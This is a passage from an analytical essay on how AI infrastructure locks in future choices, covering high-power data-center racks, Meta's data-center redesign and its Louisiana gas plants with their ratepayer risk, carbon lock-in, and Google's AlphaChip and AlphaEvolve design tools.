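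Estimates of Kyber's power draw differ widely. Nvidia's 2025 plan was for up to 600 kW per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. The version Nvidia showed in 2026 appeared to have half as many chips, and Lockwood could not tell whether it was a 300 kW rack. The Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (2026) attributes a figure of up to 1,300 kW to TrendForce. Kyber has also reportedly been delayed to 2028, which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis blames on a circuit board inside the rack (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). A large campus takes about two years to build, so anyone designing a hall today has to guess what its racks will need by then, from estimates that differ by a factor of about four.

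An older hall with a 10-megawatt supply could hold and power 1,000 racks of 10 kW each, but it could power only 44 VR200 racks. Those 44 would fit easily, but the hall would have to deliver more than twenty times as much power to each rack and remove that much more heat.

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. If air warms by 15°C as it passes through a rack, a 10 kW rack needs about half a cubic meter of air every second, and a 225 kW rack needs more than twelve. Water that warms by the same amount could cool the 225 kW rack with less than four liters a second. AI data centers therefore pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a separate water circuit, and large chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. An air-cooled hall has fans and air conditioners instead, so its owner has to add pipes, pumps and outdoor equipment to switch to liquid cooling.

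Weight can also be a problem. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* mentions floors reinforced for racks of more than 1,500 kilograms. Since a rack covers about half a square meter, the floor directly beneath it must bear about three tonnes per square meter.

The remaining constraint is voltage. Today's racks distribute power internally at 54 volts. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 10 kW rack carries about 185 amperes, and a one-megawatt rack would carry about 18,500. Nvidia, which sells the equipment that would need a higher voltage, expects 54-volt distribution to reach physical limits above about 200 kW. At that voltage, a one-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars, and its power supplies would leave no room for the chips. At 800 volts, the same rack would carry 1,250 amperes.

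Nvidia is also offering a way to avoid rebuilding. It planned to release a power rack in the second half of 2026 that converts a hall's existing alternating current to 800 volts of direct current for the racks beside it. The building's own wiring stays the same (Tarre, 2026, *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*). Nvidia expects to follow the power rack in 2027 with a unit that can supply up to two megawatts to a whole row, and later with one that converts grid power directly to 800 volts for new buildings. TrendForce expects widespread use of the power racks only in 2028, because VR200 racks can still run on conventional power supplies.

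Like the Erie Railroad's third rail, the power rack is a partial fix, and it should keep many older halls in use for longer. It could also help establish a new standard that outlasts all of the equipment. Nvidia developed the design with Google and Microsoft, and says more than 80 companies are building products to the shared specification. It also says the same power infrastructure will serve racks from 100 kW to over a megawatt. If so, the standard would leave later designers a lot of freedom, though they would still have a reason to choose 800 volts even if another voltage suited their chips better.

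Money is probably not the main obstacle to a retrofit. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* puts the extra cost of liquid cooling and stronger power distribution in a new building at $2.5 to $5 million per megawatt. Converting a working hall could cost more, and the owner loses income while it is closed. But Bernstein estimates that the computing hardware costs about $20 million per megawatt, so even an expensive conversion may be worthwhile if the site has power that is hard to get elsewhere.

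### Meta's change of design in 2022

Meta, the owner of Facebook, decided in late 2022 that the data centers it was building were wrong for AI. The construction company Per Aarsleff had signed a contract on August 3 to add two buildings to Meta's campus in Odense, Denmark, for 2.4 billion Danish kroner (about $343 million). Meta ended the contract in December. By then, Aarsleff had done earthwork and concrete work and dug kilometers of cable trenches, according to the trade publication DCD. IT Pro's *Meta terminates $300 million Denmark data centre expansion contract* adds that the work included sewers, a canteen and a 1,000-space car park.

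DCD reported that Meta had 11 projects under development and was reworking some of them for liquid-cooled halls. Odense was the only one without a new plan. DCD also reported that Meta paused a 900,000-square-foot data center in Temple, Texas, where work had begun that spring. Meta stopped work on the old designs before it had finished the new ones. But it completed a third building at Odense that was already well advanced, and DCD expected it to finish other nearly complete halls to the old design. The replacement rule predicts this, since finishing such a building costs much less than starting another.

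Meta recorded a charge of $1,341 million for abandoned data center assets in its 2022 accounts (Meta, 2023) and reversed $224 million of it the following year (Meta, 2024). That left about $1.1 billion, or 3.5% of its capital spending in 2022. By early 2024, Meta was increasing construction again, using the new design. The charge doesn't include the value of the computing the delayed halls would have provided, or the effect on others such as the Odense heating utility, which expected to use the data center's waste heat.

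AI may not explain all of the cancellations. Meta's share price had fallen sharply, it was laying off about 11,000 people, and it described the new design as cheaper as well as better suited to AI. Meta may therefore have incurred some of the $1.1 billion to cut costs rather than to adapt to AI.

The work at Odense was an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense if Meta's engineers had settled on liquid cooling by August, but if they decided later, the loss was regrettable and not avoidable given what they knew. DCD could not see why the company would sign a contract for the old type of building if it was already planning another.

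In either case, Meta could change course at a modest price because most of the halls were still empty and because it owned the projects and would benefit from the new ones itself. The Illinois Central could likewise convert its own route without waiting for the rest of the South. A landlord with a finished building, a bank loan and a tenant on a long lease would first need the lender and the tenant to agree.

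### The inherited fleet

A later AI system can also use the chips themselves. A trained model is a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, and a company can copy them onto servers it already owns. A more efficient system can therefore start running immediately on the servers its owner bought for an earlier one.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. A server with eight current AI chips uses about 12 kW and performs about 30 petaFLOP/s, where one petaFLOP/s is a million billion calculations per second. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it can power

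1,000,000 / 12 ≈ 83,000 servers,

which together perform 83,000 × 30 ≈ 2.5 million petaFLOP/s.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the evidence in 2020, took 1 petaFLOP/s as a central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. By that measure, one gigawatt is equivalent to about 2.5 million brains. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of his central estimate to a hundred times it, so the answer could be anything from 25,000 to 250 million brains. These figures cover only the hardware, and there may not yet be software that uses the chips as well as a brain uses its neurons.

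Suppose a company develops a system that can do a skilled person's work using 1 petaFLOP/s. It can run 2.5 million copies on this campus. The copies can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they could do the work of about 11 million people. A year later, the company finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power. It can now run 25 million copies on the same chips.

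Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, that would be enough power to run the equivalent of roughly 50 to 75 million brains.

Practical limits affect how much of an existing fleet a new model can use. The fleet is usually busy, so the owner has to take chips away from paying customers or other research. The model also has to suit the old hardware. If it needs 72 closely connected chips, for example, it may run slowly on servers that connect only eight. But the effect remains large even if only a fraction of the fleet is suitable. If the chips are already in place when a much more capable AI system is developed, most of the construction delay has already passed, and society has less time to adjust than people sometimes expect.

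### What would be left after a crash?

Kshirsagar argues that the AI boom may leave society much less than earlier booms did. Many investors in American railroads, electricity and telecommunications lost their money, but the infrastructure they paid for stayed in use. Railroad tracks from the 1880s were still economically useful in the 1920s, power plants and transmission lines lasted 40 to 50 years, and much of the optical fiber from the 1990s is in use today. By contrast, Kshirsagar expects two-year-old AI chips to be of little use to a new company after a crash, because its largest competitors would have newer ones.

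This is a fair description of chips, but they account for only 39% of Bernstein's total. For each rack, Bernstein counts $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure, so about 42% of the money goes into things that mostly last longer. A bankrupt company would leave behind halls, transformers, a grid connection and permission to use the land for a data center. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Nvidia has gone further and argued that computing capacity is itself a kind of infrastructure. That argument doesn't make old chips last longer, and Nvidia gains if investors accept it.

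The shells are worth most to someone who wants to run AI, as Nvidia's power rack for older halls suggests, and may be worth very little for other purposes. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* warns that such specialized buildings are hard to lease or sell, and that even before the AI boom, abandoned data centers often stood empty for long periods. Permits may not carry over to a new design. DCD noted that Meta's redesigned projects might need new approval from local authorities.

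Kshirsagar's second argument does not depend on how long anything lasts. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and electricity companies could charge, so farmers and manufacturers kept much of the benefit. The large cloud companies face no such limits, can see which of their customers' products are succeeding, and sell competing products themselves. Long-lived shells would not necessarily change this. A newcomer given an empty gigawatt campus for free would still need about $20 billion for the hardware, which few companies other than the current leaders could raise.

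The old chips may be more useful than Kshirsagar allows, though. They would be poor at training the most advanced models, but a more efficient model could make them useful again for ordinary work. Kshirsagar accepts that much more efficient software could weaken the leaders' advantage, and suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could be the lasting asset after a crash. Weights do not wear out, and an old fleet could run them for as long as its owner could afford the electricity.

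### Who pays to clear an obsolete site?

If nobody wants to reuse a site, someone has to remove the equipment and perhaps the building. *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete* (Neuman, 2026) reports that communities are increasingly worried that the developer will be bankrupt by then. The local government or a later owner would then have to pay for the removal, or the building would stay where it is.

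The usual remedy in other industries is a bond. An oil company generally has to provide financial security before it drills, and the regulator can spend that money if the company doesn't clean up. Columbia Law School recommends the same for data centers, along with a removal plan that binds any later owner. A few places have started to require financial commitments. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to post a bond and to clear a data center within twelve months of the end of its useful life. An Ohio rule from 2025 requires large data centers to commit to paying for most of the grid capacity they reserve, and to pay an exit fee if they leave early. That protects other electricity customers if a project fails, but it doesn't pay for demolition.

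The right size for a bond is hard to determine. *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development*, by the law firm Taft, lists future demolition prices, disposal rules and the resale value of the equipment among the unknowns. If the bond is too small, the public pays part of the bill, but a large bond makes every project more expensive, including those that another company would gladly take over.

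Clearance rules can also require the removal of the parts most worth keeping. Susquehanna County's removal requirement includes cabling, electrical components and "any other associated facilities". Columbia Law School suggests that governments could instead take over abandoned sites and use their power lines for renewable energy, much as solar farms and batteries now use the grid connections at old coal plants. To keep that option, a county would have to exempt the electrical equipment from removal or allow more than twelve months to find someone who can use it.

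## Power plants and grid connections: Meta's campus in Louisiana

A data hall may stay in use through several generations of chips, and a power station can last longer than the hall. In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center on 2,250 acres in Richland Parish, a rural area in northeastern Louisiana. Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest electricity company, proposed building three gas-fired power stations to supply it.

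Each of the three gas plants has a capacity of 754 megawatts (MW). They are combined-cycle plants, in which a gas turbine generates electricity and its hot exhaust makes steam for a second turbine. Entergy put their cost at $3.2 billion, or about $5 billion with transmission lines and other equipment. Two of the sites are next to the campus, and the third is north of Baton Rouge.

The Louisiana Public Service Commission, whose five elected members regulate the state's utilities, approved the plan by four votes to one on August 20, 2025. According to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), Entergy skipped the usual bidding process because Meta wanted the power quickly. The main argument in favor, according to the commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025), was that the project would bring jobs to one of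 the poorest parts of the state. The Sierra Club and Walmart supported the settlement. Consumer groups opposed it. So did a coalition of about 28 industrial companies, including ExxonMobil and Dow, which feared having to subsidize Meta.

Seven months later, Entergy announced seven more gas plants for the same campus, with a combined capacity of over 5,200 MW, and about 240 miles of new high-voltage lines. Together, the ten plants would have a capacity of about 7,500 MW. By Fortune's (2026) calculation, that would increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30%. It is also about six times what New Orleans uses on a peak summer day.

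The commission agreed in April 2026 to consider the seven plants on a fast track, again by four votes to one (WBRZ, *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*, 2026). It plans to vote on them on December 16, 2026. At the start of December, opponents asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had created the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, 2026).

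### Who pays after the contract ends?

The companies involved have made promises of very different lengths.

| Commitment | Length |
|---|---|
| Meta's lease on the data center | Four years at a time |
| Contract for electricity | 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years |
| Entergy's contract for gas transport | 20 years, from 2028 to 2048 |
| Period over which Entergy recovers the cost of the first three plants | 30 years |
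| Physical life of a gas plant | Often more than 30 or 40 years |

During the first 15 years, Meta's side has to pay a minimum bill that covers the full cost of the three plants. After that, it can leave. If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion in equal yearly amounts over 30 years, starting when the contract starts, it will recover about $107 million a year. The amount still unrecovered when Meta leaves would therefore depend on how long it stays.

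| Meta stays for | Cost of the three plants still to recover |
|---|---|
| 4 years | $2.8 billion |
| 15 years | $1.6 billion |
| 20 years | $1.1 billion |
| 30 years | Nothing |

If Meta leaves after 15 years, Entergy will ask its other customers to pay the remaining $1.6 billion. They would also owe a return on that balance, because regulators normally let utilities profit from their investments. At an 8% return, customers would owe $235 million in the sixteenth year, made up of $107 million of the balance and $128 million in return. Entergy Louisiana has about 1.1 million customers, so the average would be a little over $210 each. Households would pay less than the average, since factories use far more electricity.

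But the customers would get electricity for their money. Running at 70% of capacity, the three plants would generate about 13.9 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so $235 million works out to about $17 per MWh. If the electricity is worth at least $17 per MWh more than the fuel and upkeep needed to generate it, the other customers lose nothing when Meta leaves.

Entergy expects to be well above that line. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project*, the company argues that Louisiana will need the plants in the 2040s whether or not Meta stays. This is plausible, since Entergy will have older plants to replace. But Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI has collapsed, when other data centers would be closing too. The region would then have spare electricity just when Entergy was looking for another buyer.

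Meta could also leave much sooner. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), a lawyer's filing to the commission, describes how Meta changed the ownership of the campus around the time of the 2025 vote. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%. Meta rents the data center and can leave as early as 2033. If it does, the owners will sell the campus, and Meta has promised to cover any shortfall to the bondholders and Blue Owl. Meta also guaranteed part of the electricity contract, but the guarantee is capped, and the exit fee does not cover the full cost of the plants.

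Miller argues that the guarantee may no longer be enforceable, because the company that signed the electricity contract is no longer a Meta subsidiary. That depends on how the guarantee is worded. More tellingly, the investors negotiated full protection against Meta's departure, while the regulators' staff tried and failed to get an exit fee covering all the costs.

All of this is hard for outsiders to check. The Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) approved the plants but expressly did not approve Entergy's contracts with Meta, although it can review them later. In 2026, a judge ruled that Meta had to provide more information about the expansion, but the commissioners canceled the subpoena (Arbaje, 2026, *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks*). Most of the detailed criticism comes from one expert, Cathy Kunkel, who testified for the groups opposing the plants. Entergy,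 by contrast, estimates that Meta's payments will save other customers $2.65 billion over 20 years.

### What a later user inherits

Suppose a company in the early 2040s has a much more capable AI system and needs a gigawatt of power immediately. Richland Parish would have power stations, high-voltage lines, a gas pipeline with several years left on its contract, and land where residents are used to data centers. The company could have its system running within months if it found a hall there that suited its chips. On an empty site, it might wait years for the same amount of power.

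The company would not control the plants, however. It would only be a customer of Entergy, which owns them, and the commission regulates what Entergy charges. If Entergy has already used the plants to replace older ones, there may be no spare power for the newcomer. In terms of the four questions, the plants are long-lived, and Entergy and the commission's five elected members can decide whom they serve.

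A power station that supplies a whole grid can still serve hospitals and factories if AI companies stop needing it. Some AI companies are instead building gas generators that serve only their own site. In Memphis, xAI started its first large data center in 2024 partly on portable gas turbines, because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, reports from an industry conference that developers increasingly treat on-site generation as permanent instead of as a backup. The owner of an on-site plant can replace it without asking a utility's other customers, and those customers don't pay if the plant fails. But if the plant has no grid connection, nobody else can use its electricity, although a portable turbine can be moved to another site.

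### Carbon lock-in

Gas plants could also commit Louisiana to burning gas for decades. Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" for this in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), which extends Arthur's idea of increasing returns from a single technology to the organizations around it. For electricity, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Demand grows, and the utility meets it with the kind of plant its engineers already know how to build.
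2. Regulators let the utility recover the cost with a profit, so the utility earns more by building more.
3. Larger plants and more experience make electricity cheaper, and customers respond by using more of it.
4. Pipelines, trained workers, lenders, rules and political supporters accumulate around the plants. Each of them has a reason to favor another plant of the same kind.

According to *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), the technology becomes part of a web of infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investments that resists change even when something better is available.

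Much of this applies to Louisiana. Entergy's four-year capital spending plan rose from $43 billion to $57 billion, and Energy Connects' *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* notes that regulated utilities earn their profits by building. Less than three months after the vote, a pipeline company also committed to expanding a line and carrying gas for Entergy until January 2048 (Bloomberg Government's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025)). The regulators and the utility are also close. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that an Entergy vice president twice wrote or edited commissioners' motions, in support of projects for Meta and Hyundai.

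The third step fits Meta's case badly, because Unruh's utilities grew as a result of their power getting cheaper, and new gas plants are getting more expensive. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the first three plants is already over its original budget. Meta then asked for seven more. On the figures given earlier, electricity is only about an eighth of the yearly cost of an AI campus, so an AI company can accept expensive power if it arrives soon. The need for power quickly, instead of falling prices, is driving growth here, and this may not last if AI companies become less hurried.

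Under the replacement rule, lock-in could continue anyway. Suppose gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (MMBtu, the usual US unit for gas sales) and a plant burns 6.5 MMBtu per MWh, so fuel costs $26 per MWh. Construction adds about $26 per MWh in the first year, which brings the cost of a new plant's electricity to about $52. If solar panels with batteries can do the same job for $40, a utility that has built nothing should choose them, but one that already has the gas plant should keep running it, because the construction cost is sunk and the fuel costs less than switching to solar.

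On the same figures, a charge of just over $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide would change that decision by making solar cheaper, since the plant emits about 0.34 tonnes per MWh. A government could impose such a charge at any time, although it would also raise electricity bills.

Entergy's pipeline contract is for 250,000 MMBtu of gas a day, enough to run the first three plants at about 70% of capacity. At that rate, the three plants would emit nearly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and all ten would emit about 16 million. Entergy says the seven new plants could later capture their carbon or burn some hydrogen, but neither it nor Meta has committed to paying for these changes.

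### Can clean power break the pattern?

Meta also agreed to pay for 1,500 MW of solar power alongside the first three gas plants and to help fund up to 2,500 MW of renewable capacity alongside the next seven. Solar panels in the southern United States produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the full 4,000 MW, if it were all solar, would supply about 1,000 MW on average. That would add roughly a fifth to what the ten gas plants would generate at 70% of capacity.

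Gui and Dai model when clean power replaces fossil fuel and when it only allows AI to grow. A government first decides how much renewable capacity to provide, and an AI developer then chooses how capable a system to build. The energy the system needs is proportional to x^(1+α), where x is its capability and α is zero or more, so energy rises faster than capability whenever α is above zero. With α = 0.6, a system twice as capable needs about three times as much energy.

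The result depends on how much more customers will pay for the better system. If they pay four times as much, the developer builds it even when some of the power has to come from gas. Extra solar farms then power more AI but don't fully replace the gas. If customers pay only twice as much, energy costs limit how much the developer builds, and a large enough expansion of renewables can supply all of its power. Gui and Dai think the first case may apply to today's most advanced systems. Their model covers only one period and doesn't include power plants that outlast it, so it may underestimate how long gas would stay in use.

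Technology companies have also chosen nuclear power. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor that Constellation Energy is reopening at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 2025, Meta signed a 20-year contract for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. These contracts also bind their buyers for far longer than any AI model lasts, but they preserve low-carbon plants that other people could use later. However, they add little new power, partly because Clinton was already running.

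Upgrading a working reactor is a good deal where possible. Entergy plans to spend $69 million to get another 45 MW from its Waterford 3 reactor, and Utility Dive reports that the company expects to finish by 2029. The upgrade would cost about $1.5 million per megawatt, compared with $1.4 million for the first three gas plants, and a reactor's fuel is much cheaper. But Entergy would need more than 160 such upgrades to match the capacity of the ten gas plants.

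Data centers could also reduce the need for new power plants by using less electricity when demand is highest. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could serve another 76 gigawatts of demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. Most power plants are partly idle except on the hottest and coldest days, so the grid has room for flexible users the rest of the time.

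This would be much harder in Richland Parish. The national estimate spreads the new demand over the whole country, where it equals about a tenth of peak demand. The first phase of Meta's campus alone would raise demand on Entergy's Louisiana system by roughly 30%, according to the industrial companies that opposed it. Flexibility could reduce the number of new plants, but it could not fit a load that large into the existing system. Flexibility would help more if AI companies built smaller data centers in many places.

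### Does a powered site attract more building?

Meta's campus has grown quickly since the first approval. The plan in 2025 was for about 2.2 gigawatts, and the campus could now reach 5. Meta has also bought another 1,400 acres, according to Fortune. This looks like the pattern in the portage towns, where one generation's choice of location drew the next generation to the same place.

But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already spoken of 5 gigawatts in July 2025, a month before the commission voted. The later plants may therefore be stages of an existing plan rather than new investment attracted by a site that already had power. The evidence so far covers only Meta, and a better test would be whether other companies come to Richland Parish to use the same lines and workers.

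A stronger reason to expect clustering is that starting somewhere else takes so long. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had requested its grid connection nearly five years earlier. Entergy announced when construction began that the two plants beside Meta's campus had gone through a new, faster connection study. An AI company with a willing utility can avoid part of the wait, which gives it a reason to return to the same utility for its next campus.

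Gas turbines are scarce too. At the end of 2025, the American manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for roughly 80 gigawatts, about four years of production at the rate it planned to reach in 2026. A company that ordered early can build while later buyers wait. This advantage is temporary, because manufacturers can expand, but four years is longer than most AI models stay in use. Even a far more capable AI system would have to use whatever power was already available while it waited for more.

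### Contracts that put the risk on the customer

A large-load tariff sets standard terms for customers that need a great deal of electricity. It can prevent much of the dispute seen in Louisiana by settling who bears the risk before anything is built. *In the Dark*, a paper by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics on Entergy's business in neighboring Mississippi, recommends that such terms include a minimum contract length, an exit fee and collateral.

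The length of the contract matters most. Under the Ohio rule mentioned earlier, large data centers have to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. That covers the period when a project is most likely to fail, but the utility would still have to recover more than half the cost of a new gas plant afterward. A contract as long as the plant's accounting life would shift all the risk to the customer. Few AI companies would want to sign one, since they can't know whether they will need the site in 2055, and a state that required one might lose the project to another state.

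A shorter recovery period would have the same effect. If Meta paid off the first three plants over 15 years instead of 30, its yearly payment toward their construction would rise from $107 million to $213 million, before any return to Entergy. Other customers would have no construction costs left to pay, and Louisiana would have three working plants that cost it only fuel and upkeep. The extra $107 million a year is small compared with the tens of billions Meta's campus costs. Meta's reluctance to cover everything suggests that it places a high value on being able to leave, or that Louisiana did not bargain hard enough.

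### How early building closes sites

The first large user in a region also takes what is easiest to get. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, a 21-year-old gas plant in Texas. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, concluded that Entergy needs the extra power partly to serve Meta until the new plants are ready, and that the purchase could add $8 or more to an average customer's monthly bill (Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026)). Entergy and Meta reply that Entergy planned the purchase before Meta arrived. If Sisung is right, the next data center in Louisiana will find less spare capacity and less goodwill. The governor has already ordered new protections for ratepayers and communities, which would apply to later companies that want state tax incentives.

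Voters can rule out sites more directly. On November 3, 2026, they voted on 41 local measures restricting data center construction in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and nearly all the results went against the industry. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

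People who voted on these measures had often seen or read about data centers elsewhere, so a project in one county can keep later companies from building in another. Arthur's model of increasing returns leaves out this kind of path dependence, in which each new project may also create opponents. Voters can reverse a local ban at another election, which is much easier than removing a power station. But while the bans last, they raise the value of sites that already have permission and power, which mostly belong to the companies that built first.

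## Chips and code that AI helps to design: Google's TPUs and AlphaEvolve

AI systems already do part of the work in chip design and programming, whereas Meta's Louisiana campus and the power stations beside it were built for AI but designed by people. Google is the best-documented case. It makes its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and has used two AI systems to design parts of them. AlphaChip arranges components on a chip, and AlphaEvolve improves code, including the code that describes circuits.

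### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

Engineers divide a chip into blocks. A block may contain a few hundred large components, mostly memory, and tens of thousands to millions of small logic cells. Engineers have to decide where the large components go before the wiring can start. Placing them far apart makes the wires between them longer, which wastes power and slows the signals, but placing them too close together leaves no room for the wires.

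AlphaChip, which Google first described in 2020, treats this as a kind of game.

1. It divides the block into a grid and places one large component at a time, each in the center of a grid cell.
2. After the last one, a conventional program arranges the small cells around them in clusters.
3. Another program estimates the length of the wires, the density of the components and the congestion of the wiring, and combines them into a single cost: wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.
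4. AlphaChip receives this cost as a penalty, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to a low one.

AlphaChip learns slowly because it gets no feedback until it has placed every component, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also notes. To speed up learning, Google trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs before it starts on a new one, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. On an open-source processor, a version without this pretraining needed 48 hours to come close to what a pretrained version produced in six.

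Google has used more of AlphaChip's layouts in each generation of TPU. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the sixth-generation Trillium, as well as seven in a general-purpose processor.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

In 2021, Google's researchers reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) disputes this, based on several rounds of tests. It mainly compares AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves it. To avoid getting stuck, simulated annealing also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but less often as the search goes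 on.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the first tests were unfair. They said the critics had not pre-trained AlphaChip, had used 26 programs to collect experience where the *Nature* study used 512, had stopped training too soon, and had chosen test chips with outdated manufacturing processes. *Nature* had meanwhile investigated the original paper and upheld it.

The critics then reran the tests with Google's pre-trained model, ten times as many data-collecting programs, longer training and some more modern test chips. Across nine cases, simulated annealing produced shorter wires in seven and a lower cost-function value in six, while AlphaChip did better on a signal-timing measure in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. AlphaChip also needed far more computing: for the design of one four-core processor, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared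 with about 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for a commercial tool.

These results are hard to dismiss, but they come from public test designs, whereas Google uses AlphaChip on blocks that resemble the ones it was trained on. Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Outsiders can't repeat it, because the tools' licenses forbid public comparisons, and Cheng and colleagues say the original code and data were still not fully available in November 2025. AlphaChip is probably useful to Google, but the public evidence doesn't show that it beats the best conventional methods.

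The dispute may matter less for later AI systems than it seems to, because Google draws up new layouts for each generation of TPU and a poor layout goes out of use when its chip is retired. But Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, say that an AI chip takes two to three years to design, make and install, and they assume six years of use when they calculate its emissions. On those figures, a model that runs on a TPU in its last year depends on design work that began eight or nine years earlier.

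### How AlphaEvolve improves code

AlphaEvolve works on programs instead of layouts. A person gives it a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, a second program that scores any proposed solution. The system then repeats a loop that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes in detail.

1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
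2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles each new version, runs it and scores it with the evaluator.
4. It adds the best correct versions to the database and starts again.

The selection rules also preserve some variety, so the search doesn't settle too early on small variations of one program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

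In scheduling, the system looks for better rules for assigning jobs to servers. Suppose a server has 10 processor cores and 10 gigabytes of memory. Two jobs that each need five cores and one gigabyte would use all the cores and leave eight gigabytes of memory unused. A better rule would pair a job that needs many cores with one that needs a lot of memory. Google's data centers run so many jobs that even a slightly better rule saves a lot of computing capacity.

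Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and a second report a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), give these results.

| Where Google used AlphaEvolve | Reported result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average | 2025 |
| A kernel (a small, heavily used program) for training Gemini | Kernel runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time | 2025 |
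| Another kernel, used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| An arithmetic circuit in a future TPU | Removes unnecessary bits | 2025 |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less redundant writing to storage | 2026 |

At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, the scheduling rule alone is worth roughly $245 million of new capacity for every gigawatt Google runs. The training result is more modest. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% cut in Gemini's training time means the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total. The saving also speeds up the development of AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, but at 1% a round, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds.

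By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the chip. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected outside customers in December 2025 and to everyone in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). One customer, the chipmaking company Substrate, used it to speed up simulations of how light prints circuits onto silicon. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, now run a company called Ricursive Intelligence. Sequoia Capital describes the company's aim as making chip companies "designless", so that any firm could order a custom chip without employing chip designers.

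Outside Google, results depend heavily on how engineers set up the AI system. In *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026), language models wrote algorithms for placing components on chips. A small model trained on the task made the wires 1.6% to 4.2% shorter than a standard tool did on five test chips. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did worse than the standard tool on four of the five, and on one it nearly doubled the length of the wires.

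Ordinary programming has changed even faster. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites a survey of professional developers in which 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work was moving toward checking it.

### The hardware lottery

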